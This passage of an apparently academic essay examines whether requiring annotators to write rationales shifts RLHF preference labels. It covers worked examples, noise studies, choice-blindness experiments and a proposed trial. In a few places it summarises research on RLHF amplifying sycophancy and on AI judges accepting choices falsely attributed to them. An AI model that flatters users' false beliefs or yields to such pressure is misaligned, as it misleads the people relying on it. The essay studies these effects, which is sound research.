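4. Training the AI model to score well enlarges the shift.

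Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a parallel argument about the stress annotators may be under while they work. Their mathematics applies equally to rationales. They say nobody has measured the size of their proposed effect in real systems.

In the Christmas example, let A be one unit better on an easily stated attribute, its numbered steps, and B one unit better on a hard one, its fitting tone. Annotators who don't have to give reasons put a weight of 0.8 on steps and 1.2 on tone. A's lead is then 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and

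P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.40

so A wins 40% of comparisons. If writing rationales exchanges the two weights, A's lead becomes +0.4 and it wins 60%. The reward model then ranks A above B, the reverse of what it would have learned without the rationales.

These figures are invented, and swapping the weights is a large shift. If rationales only moved the weights to 0.95 and 1.05, A would win 47.5% of comparisons. Even if every label came with a rationale, B would still lead, but by 0.1 instead of 0.4.

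### Random error and a shared shift

Annotators also make random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. If random error flips 20% of the labels, A keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of B's:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

More generally, if p is A's share of wins without errors and e is the share of labels flipped, the new share p′ satisfies

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random flips move A's share towards 50% but can't push it past 50% unless they affect more than half of the labels. With enough data, most labels therefore still favour B. The table shows the probability that most labels favour A, which is the wrong result by the annotators' original weights.

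| Labels | A's expected share of wins | Chance that A gets most of 101 labels | Chance that A gets most of 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, no rationales | 40% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| 20% flipped at random | 44% | 11% | Below 0.01% |
| Rationales exchange the weights | 60% | 98% | Above 99.99% |

Collecting more labels nearly eliminates the risk from random error. With a shared shift, it makes the wrong ranking almost certain.

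Random error does some harm. In the example, it cuts B's lead from 0.40 to 0.24. Wu (2026) found the same pattern in *Aligning to Illusions* after training two reward models on randomly swapped labels. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average lead for chosen responses over rejected ones, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. Yet with 30% swapped, the smaller model still agreed with the original labels on more than 61% of pairs, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

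Errors concentrated on close pairs did much more damage. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all of the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. A modest change in weights also reverses mainly close comparisons, so this experiment resembles the effect of rationales more than random flipping does, although Wu's swaps did not consistently favour one attribute.

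### How many labels need a rationale

A developer may require rationales for only some labels. Let f be the share of labels that come with one. In the example, a rationale raises A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so A's overall share is

0.4 + 0.2f

This reaches 50% at f = 0.5, so the ranking reverses once more than half of the labels come with a rationale. Below half, B still leads, but by a smaller margin that some other small advantage of A's could outweigh.

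The threshold applies to comparisons that set numbered steps against tone, not to the whole dataset. If few comparisons bear on an attribute, a small number of biased labels can determine what the reward model learns about it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed all those containing lists. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with a list higher in 51% of pairs that were otherwise identical. Adding comparisons in which the response with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. An ordinary dataset would contain many other comparisons with lists, so it would probably take more biased labels to produce such a change.

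### How training can enlarge a small lead

The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour has a strength, λ. In the ideal case where training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by

exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

Suppose the AI model started out equally likely to write either response, and λ is 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. The trained model would write A rather than B 2% of the time with the original weights. Exchanging the weights would raise that to 98%, although annotators preferred A in only 60% of comparisons. If 60% of the labels came with a rationale, A would win 52% of comparisons, and the model would write it 69% of the time.

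Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but an experiment by Ferrara and colleagues shows that it can still enlarge a bias substantially. They signed pairs of responses with first names that signal gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured certain names. This bias would make a favoured name win roughly 70% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. After DPO, a model that was initially balanced gave the favoured kind of name a probability of 0.96.

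### Objections to the premises

Defenders of rationales can reply that writing one improves the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that having to give reasons makes annotators consider the context and trade-offs more carefully, which makes their labels more reliable. One of their examples is a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters that mention a product called Tips. An annotator who has to explain her choice is more likely to count the characters and notice that one response never names the product. Both requirements can be checked, like the moves in a puzzle, and stating reasons helped people solve puzzles.

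This reply is persuasive for facts and explicit instructions, but less so for tone. Even there, the questions on the form could make a difference. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They suggest that scoring these qualities first may have drawn attention away from formatting. GPT-4, an AI model, gave the scores, so it isn't clear that people would react the same way.

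It is also unclear whether most annotators shift in the same direction. In the experiments with faces, the weights people gave to attributes became less consistent but didn't clearly favour one kind of attribute, and opposite shifts among annotators would largely cancel out. An AI model can't reproduce the differences between annotators, because it isn't told who is judging its response. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it can express only the part of a bias that annotators share.

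Writing rationales could plausibly shift annotators' preferences in the same direction. The guidelines that Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators tell them to avoid vague statements and sentences beginning "I think that". This makes it easier to justify preferring a response because it gives clear steps than because it feels kinder. But the guidelines also tell annotators which qualities to prioritize when ranking responses, starting with overall helpfulness and then correctness, so annotators may weigh qualities similarly whether or not they write rationales.

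The shift also doesn't have to be universal to bias a reward model, since an average tendency is enough. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who rated similar prompts less consistently also gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal a shift they share. The NVIDIA project collected three to five annotations for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. This removes someone whose weights have moved in an unusual direction, but if most people's weights have moved the same way, it may remove the person whose preference stayed the same. In the worked example, a simple majority vote among three annotators would strengthen the shift, from 60% for A to 65%.

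A developer might correct a shift before the reward model learns it. Ferrara and colleagues do this by estimating how much each annotator favours a named attribute and separating that preference from quality. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the change DPO caused in the experiment with signatures. But the developer has to name the attribute in advance. When the researchers named only one of the two planted attributes, the other remained in the model.

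Labels alone also can't distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality. If everyone's bias towards numbered steps were higher by some amount, and the real value of the steps were lower by the same amount, every label would be just as probable. If some annotators judged the same pairs without writing rationales, the developer could measure how the two groups differ. The developer would still have to decide which group's weights to use, which depends on whether writing rationales makes preferences worse.

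*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one response used a format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test with rewritten responses, preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. The models may have enlarged the annotators' bias, but people who judged the rewritten pairs often liked structure too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, a lower rate than for any of the other four features tested. These results don't show what rationales contributed, if anything.

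Training doesn't always enlarge a bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common only if, among the responses the original model would write, those that show the behaviour tend to earn higher rewards. When training is strong, the highest rewards matter most. If the Christmas model's answers with numbered steps were usually worse in other ways, training could make steps rarer despite the biased labels. Training also couldn't make steps more common if the model already used them in every answer.

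Shapira and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user. The researchers then had an AI model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same process also strengthens preferences that annotators really hold, so a large change during training isn't by itself a sign of bias.

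### Three routes from a rationale to a different label

A required rationale can change a label in three ways, and the design of the annotation form affects which of them are possible.

**Looking for reasons before choosing.** An annotator who looks for something to write before deciding may think first of A's numbered steps and choose A because of them. A form that puts the rationale box above the verdict encourages this. Putting the verdict first doesn't rule it out, because annotators who know the box is coming can look for reasons silently. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote evaluation criteria first, and three annotators then labelled each pair by those criteria. The criteria are meant to affect the verdict in that design, so the label shouldn't be read as an overall preference.

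**Expectation of review.** An annotator who prefers B but expects a supervisor to ask what is wrong with A may choose A because it is easier to defend. Accountability of this kind can affect the label whether the rationale box comes before or after it, as long as annotators know before they choose that someone may read their reasons.

**Revision while writing.** An annotator might choose response B for its tone, struggle to describe that tone in the rationale, and switch to A. This can happen whenever annotators can change the label until they submit the form. The NVIDIA guidelines list the ranking before the written justifications, but they also require the ranking to fit the helpfulness scores. A response ranked "much better" must score at least two points higher. If annotators can still edit their answers, someone who lowers a score while explaining it may have to change the ranking. Some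 revisions improve the label, as when writing the rationale leads an annotator to notice a factual error.

| Design of the form | Reasons sought before the label | Expectation of review | Revision while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale first, then label | Yes | If annotators expect a reader | No, since there is no label yet |
| Label and rationale on one editable page | Yes | If annotators expect a reader | Yes |
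| Label locked, then a rationale that annotators expect | Yes, silently | If annotators expect a reader | No |
| Label locked, then an unexpected request | No | No | No |
| Machine-written rationale added later | No | No | No |

Once annotators have been asked to explain a choice, they will expect to be asked again, unless such requests are rare. Locking the label before asking for a rationale protects only that comparison, because explaining one choice can influence the next.

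During the development of Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, annotators saw rankings suggested by the latest reward models before they gave their own and explained any problems in the responses (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An annotator who starts from a suggested ranking may look for reasons to support it, as people did when they explained choices they had not made. If so, the new labels would partly repeat the earlier reward model's preferences, including any bias it had learned.

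## Evidence from annotation and ways to collect rationales

The most direct test would be to randomly assign annotators to compare AI responses with or without writing a rationale, then measure how the two groups' labels differ. We found no published experiment of this kind. The closest evidence comes from other labelling tasks in which some workers had to give reasons, and from recent studies that altered AI annotation in other ways.

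### Labelling tasks that required reasons

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only their judgment, while in the other they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Each version covered the same 700 pages, with five judgments per page. The researchers ignored the excerpts and compared the judgments with an official set made for testing search engines.

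| | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the official ones | 65% | 80% |
| Five judgments combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Asking for an excerpt may have discouraged carelessness. A worker who clicks at random still has to find a passage that fits, which takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and careless ones may have avoided the version that required an excerpt. About 8% of the workers supplied half of the judgments, so a few dozen people had a large influence on each average.

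The gain in accuracy may not extend to matters of taste. In a search for dogs to adopt, one page belonged to a sanctuary that rehomes pigs, and a worker can settle whether that page is relevant by quoting a line from it. A worker can't settle whether an AI response has a gentle tone this way, because no single line contains the tone.

McDonnell and colleagues asked workers for whole sentences partly because they feared that asking for keywords would lead workers to count any page containing the search terms as relevant. The form of the reason would then distort judgments by changing what people look for. They didn't report testing whether this happens.

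Free-text rationales, the usual kind for AI preference labels, may help less than excerpts. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which asking for written justifications did not raise accuracy by itself. Kutlu and colleagues also point out that free text is harder to check than an excerpt.

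A second experiment is relevant to whether collecting the label first helps. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. One group of 51 only answered, while another group of 116 answered, justified each answer, and then read a counterargument and could change their minds. Initial answers were right 66% of the time in the group that gave justifications and 59% in the group that only answered (p = 0.022), a difference of 7 points with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 13.

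Writing a justification can't have changed an answer that came before it. Workers may have taken more care because they knew they would have to justify their answers, or learned from the counterarguments to their earlier ones. The researchers also couldn't rule out that different kinds of workers had stayed in the two groups.

Another problem is that the correct answer for every sentence was "true", so anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have looked like better judgment. Similarly, a developer who tested rationales only on pairs where the response with numbered steps is better would mistake a bias towards numbered steps for an improvement.

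In *ER-Test* (2022), some workers only labelled items, while others also marked an explanation. Agreement was 0.74 among the first group and 0.70 among the second. These figures could mean that explaining had no effect on the labels, or that it shifted the labels of everyone who did it in the same way. To tell which, researchers would have to compare how often each group chose each label.

### Reflection before labelling and machine-written reasons

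What annotators think about before they label can shift their verdicts in the same direction. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people each rate how harmful ten social-media posts were, drawn from a set of 30. The posts were deliberately ambiguous and contained no slurs or threats. Before rating, 60 of the people read about a related dispute and discussed their own experience of the topic with an AI model. The model then turned the conversation into a short personal narrative, which they could consult while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

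On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had reflected rated the posts at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others (p = 0.029). They called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the others. They also agreed with one another less. Because reflection also raised the average, lower agreement among annotators doesn't mean that their shifts cancel out.

Everyone in this experiment wrote a rationale of at least 50 words for each post, so the experiment can't show what effect writing rationales has. People who had just talked about their experience of immigration or religion may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues argue against this because agreement fell, but agreement would also fall if people responded to that expectation to different degrees.

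Reading someone else's reasons can also change a judgment. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was "bedroom". The raters also saw an argument written by the AI model GPT-4o, such as that a bedroom is quiet and private, or that many people share theirs.

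The study used 200 answers from two sets of questions, with five ratings of each answer under each condition. In the first set, ratings averaged 3.33 with an argument in favour and 2.28 with an argument against. In the second, they averaged 3.39 and 2.62. The arguments only drew attention to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, and contained no new evidence.

Arguments in favour did not always raise ratings. Correct answers were rated lower with a supporting argument than without any argument, by 0.26 points in one set and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that when an argument defends something obvious as merely "plausible", readers take it to mean "no more than plausible". Something similar may happen to a woman who loves a painting and can think of only weak reasons for it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the drop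 may reflect other differences between the two studies. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't depend on that earlier study.

These raters read reasons but didn't write any. The result matters most for forms that show annotators a machine-written rationale and ask them to approve it, because the rationale may persuade them to approve the label too.

### Swapped choices in AI annotation

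Wu applied the choice-blindness method to AI preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. On half of the trials, a new page then showed them the response they had chosen and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Thirty-nine missed all four of their swaps.

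| Content of the justification | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objects that the response is not the one selected | 18 (9%) |
| Fits the response originally selected, although the page displayed the other | 69 (34.5%) |
| Fits the swapped response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to fit either in particular | 71 (35.5%) |

AI models did this sorting, and Wu checked the first round by hand. The second row suggests that many people were still thinking of their real choice, so "blindness" is too strong for some of these trials. Across the whole study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including people who mentioned them only in the final questionnaire. Some may have suspected an error and carried on.

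The results count against relying on rationales to confirm labels. Of the 182 rationales that accompanied an unchallenged swap, 42 supported the wrong response and 71 could have supported either. A supervisor who read those 113 rationales would have had no reason to question the labels.

These results don't show that writing a rationale distorts a label. The researcher created the mismatch after the participant had chosen. Participants didn't compare the same responses again, so there is no measure of whether their preferences changed. Every participant had to justify half of their choices, so no group chose without expecting to explain. The justification page displayed only one response, whereas a real annotation form often shows both, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

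Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges, though newer models have since replaced most of them. Each model chose between two responses, and a follow-up message calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the wrong choice as their own at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the first reply contained only the verdict, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Having written reasons seems to help some models keep to their first verdict, whether or not it is right.

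### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

The tests described earlier, in which swapped labels weakened two reward models' preferences, come from the same paper. Wu trained the models, which had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 comparisons. Larger reward models may tolerate more errors.

A developer could easily miss this damage, because the usual check is how often the reward model agrees with labels it did not see in training. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's agreement by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points, yet the model reversed its original ranking on about 20% of the test pairs.

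Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose among AI responses. For each of 200 prompts, an AI model wrote up to 64 responses, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen response. Picking the best of 64 raised this independent score by 0.335 when the model doing the picking was trained on clean labels, and by almost nothing when half of its labels were swapped. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so the problem could not be detected from those scores alone.

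None of these swaps, random or targeted, consistently favoured one attribute. So we can't use the thresholds at which a model's average lead halved (about 16% and 33% of labels) to estimate how many labels would have to come with a rationale before a reward model learned the wrong ranking.

A shared shift could be harder to deal with, because if annotators also write rationales for the test labels, those labels will contain the same shift and the reward model's agreement with them might not fall. Random errors can also favour surface features indirectly. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between response length and the smaller model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. So even if rationales only made labels noisier, they might still push a reward model towards long responses.

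### Inconsistent annotators

Annotators often disagree with themselves, even when the form stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In a dataset of ratings of AI responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs. In a second dataset, which rated how harmful prompts were, they differed by that much in 36% of pairs. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

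Removing the less consistent annotators from the harm ratings flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More prompts came out as harmful because the remaining annotators had given higher ratings.

This may not be a correction, because the direction of cause is unclear. Consistency could lead to high ratings, but high ratings could also produce consistency, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

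This study did not vary whether annotators gave reasons. It filtered annotators, which changes whose judgments count, while asking for a rationale may change the judgments of the same people. The results still show that the verdicts are sensitive. A difference of about 13 points between more and less consistent annotators was enough to reverse nearly one majority in five, so a change to the form could matter without having a dramatic effect on each annotator. It is unknown whether rationales have an effect anywhere near that size.

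### Ways to collect labels and reasons

Some other datasets put the label before the reasons, as NVIDIA's guidelines do. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators chose an answer and then marked the words that justified it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators gave a label, an explanation and then their confidence.

The table compares how well five designs protect the label from the effects of searching for reasons, expecting a review, and revising while writing. The costs are based on the pay rates in *ER-Test*, which were $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for an explanation of a given label, and $0.35 for both. These costs are only a guide, because writing a paragraph about an AI response probably takes longer than writing those explanations did.

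| Design | Protection for the label | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Label and rationale on one editable page | None | $0.35 |
| Label locked, then a rationale | Blocks revision | $0.35 |
| Label locked, then a rationale for a random 10% of items | Blocks revision and weakens the other two routes | $0.26 |
| Some annotators label and others explain | Blocks all three routes | $0.55 |
| Label and rationale, then a second label days later | None for the first label, partial for the second | $0.60 |

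Locking the label is easy, but it stops an annotator from correcting a mistake she discovers while writing. A better form would keep the first label and let her add a second. The developer could then see how often writing changed the label and in which direction. Locking also doesn't remove the effect of expecting to explain, which may account for the better first answers in the experiment by Drapeau and colleagues.

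**Asking for rationales on a random subset** of choices gives annotators less reason to prepare a defence for every one. It may not remove the incentive, since even a modest chance of having to justify their choices affected Simonson's students. It also produces a tenth as many rationales, which is enough to check quality but may be too few to train a reward model to give reasons.

A developer can turn the random subset into a small experiment by telling annotators, before they choose, that they will have to explain their choice. If annotators prefer responses with numbered steps more often on those items than on the others, the request has probably changed their labels. This comparison will tend to underestimate the effect, because explaining some choices may influence the choices annotators don't have to explain.

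**Separate annotators** protect the preference labels best, since the people who label never have to explain. However, *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) warns that people who explain someone else's label may not believe it is correct, so their explanation may be only a guess. It recommends asking them whether they agree with the label. The developer can then discard explanations from people who disagree, but this leaves fewer explanations for close comparisons, where they would be most useful.

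The problem returns if the second person can change the label. In a study of search results, McDonnell and colleagues found that reviewers who saw another worker's judgment and excerpt corrected 82% of the errors and introduced none, but those judgments had official answers. A choice between two responses that differ in tone has no such answer, and a reviewer who reads a fluent defence of one may simply come to share the first annotator's view.

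Machine-written rationales like those of Just and colleagues are a model's guesses about why people chose as they did, so researchers can't use them to tell whether an annotator misread the question.

**A repeat label** is better for measuring distortion than for preventing it, and it needs a comparison group because people change their minds anyway. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and they saw some of the examples again later without warning. One annotator kept the same label for 61 of 80 repeats and the other for 67 of 80, or 80% overall.

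The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose two groups of annotators each label 100 pairs of responses twice, and one response in each pair has numbered steps. In the group that writes no rationales, 10 labels switch to the response with steps and 10 switch away from it. In the group that writes rationales only the first time, perhaps 5 switch to it and 15 switch away, as annotators go back to judging the way they usually do. Both groups changed 20 labels, but only the second group's changes show that its first labels favoured steps.

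Having people label the same item again can also miss a lasting effect of explaining. In the Swedish experiments on political opinions, explaining a false answer still influenced participants a week later. Labels from people who never explained anything are therefore a safer comparison than second labels from people who did. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could learn something about how reliable their labels are by repeating even a small set of items, which keeps the cost down.

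People can change their reasons without changing their verdict, so comparing rationales is a poor substitute for comparing labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* compares the explanations that the same annotators gave when they judged a claim against a text and then against a picture. Of 850 pairs of explanations, 157 contained different reasons for the same label.

### A proposed trial

A randomised trial could settle most of what these studies leave open. It should recruit people who have agreed in advance to a task that may involve writing, so that they can't choose their group by avoiding writing. Everyone would first label ten pairs of AI responses without giving reasons. The researchers would then assign each person at random to one of four groups.

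| Group | Task for each pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | Label only |
| 2 | Write a short summary of the user's question, then label |
| 3 | Label and write a rationale on one editable page |
| 4 | Label, lock the label, then write a rationale that the annotator knew was coming |

The main comparison is between groups 1 and 3, because it shows what changes when a developer adds a rationale box. Group 2 also spends extra time writing, but about the question rather than the responses, so comparing it with group 3 helps isolate the effect of giving reasons. The difference between groups 3 and 4 shows how much revision contributes. Group 4 can still differ from group 1 if annotators choose responses that will be easy to explain.

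Each person would label 40 pairs in which one response is better on an easily stated attribute, such as clear steps, and the other is better on one that is harder to state, such as a fitting tone. A pilot study, rather than the researchers' intuition, should determine which attributes are easy to state. In the pilot, some people would label without giving reasons and others would explain their preferences. An attribute would count as easily stated if people mention it more often than its weight in the labels given without reasons would predict.

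The main outcome is the share of these labels that go to the response with the easily stated advantage. A shift of 5 percentage points is a reasonable target. It is smaller than the 7.5 points that a mild change in weights produced in the Christmas example, and still large enough to matter in training. If every label came from a different person, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require

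2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 1,570 labels per group

But some annotators like numbered steps more than others, so 40 labels from one person contain less information than 40 labels from 40 people. If two labels by the same person correlate at 0.1, which is an assumption to check in the pilot, the number of people needed is

1,570 × (1 + 39 × 0.1)/40 ≈ 192 annotators per group

Recruiting 220 people per group, or 880 in all, would allow for about one in eight dropping out. Collecting more labels from each person would help little, since even an unlimited number would still require about 157 people. Using the ten initial labels to adjust for each person's taste should help more. The trial would need about four times as many people to detect a shift of 2.5 points.

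With 192 people per group, the 95% interval around the main result would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, so a result close to zero would rule out a shift much larger than that.

A shift alone wouldn't show that the labels had become worse, so the trial needs further outcomes:

- accuracy on 20 extra pairs in which one response contains a factual error
- labels for ten of the same pairs a week later, with no rationale in any group
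- satisfaction with a response to a real question of the annotator's own, a week after choosing it from two
- the scores that reward models trained on each group's labels give to responses that differ only in format

The trial could detect a difference in satisfaction of about 0.29 standard deviations, well below the roughly 0.7 in the poster experiment. For the reward models, the researchers could draw the 40 pairs at random from a pool of about 1,900, giving each pair about four labels in every group.

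If group 3 favours numbered steps more than group 1 does, but is no better at spotting errors and is less satisfied a week later, developers would have good reason not to ask for rationales when collecting labels about style. If group 3 makes the same shift but is more satisfied, writing reasons has probably helped people notice something they value.

### When a reflective label is preferable

A reflective label is one an annotator gives after working out her reasons. Wu recommends considering methods that require annotators to state their criteria before choosing, which is the opposite of locking the label before asking for reasons. The recommendation is more convincing for some questions than for others.

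The case for asking annotators to explain their answers is strongest for factual questions, where the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Having to explain can prompt an annotator to check her answer, as in the example of the advertisements. The gain on search results supports this. So does *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), in which annotators discussed their labels with an AI model that questioned them. They revised some labels, and accuracy rose on the task that had known answers.

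Writing a reason helps only if it makes the annotator check the response. In Wu's experiment, one participant called a response "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet and got the facts wrong. Annotators would be more likely to check if they were asked for a source, or for the sentence that contains the error, than if they were asked "Why did you prefer this response?"

There is a case for reflection even on ethical questions, which lack an answer key. Suppose a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages. One response is warm and helpful, and the other raises the partner's privacy. An annotator might like the first but realise, when she has to explain why, that she has ignored the harm to the partner. As in the hiring example, her verdict affects other people, who can reasonably expect her to have reasons she could give them.

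An ethical rationale can still be one-sided. An annotator who expects a supervisor to read it may cite whichever rule is easiest to quote and overlook the user's distress. In the study by Munir and colleagues, harm ratings could have been higher because reflection helped people notice real hostility in the posts or because it led them to see hostility that wasn't there. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, since people disagree about the correct ratings.

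Asking annotators whether they agree with a way of judging gives some further evidence. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people one of two rules for deciding which of two paths through a game was better, then asked how often they agreed with the rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.2 for judging a path by its score so far and 6.3 for judging it by the best final score still possible. A study could similarly show annotators their first label and their reflective one side by side and ask which they endorse. They might favour the later one to seem consistent, so the form should not reveal which label came first.

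Most AI responses raise several kinds of question at once, so a developer can't sort comparisons into factual, ethical and stylistic ones. Splitting the annotation form would be more practical. Annotators could first choose the response they would rather receive, without giving reasons, and then say separately whether either response contains an error or could harm someone, with a rationale for that answer. This keeps the need to give reasons from changing their judgment of tone, but still makes them check for errors and harm. The developer then has to decide how much an error should count against a response that people prefer, a decision that a single overall label leaves to each annotator.
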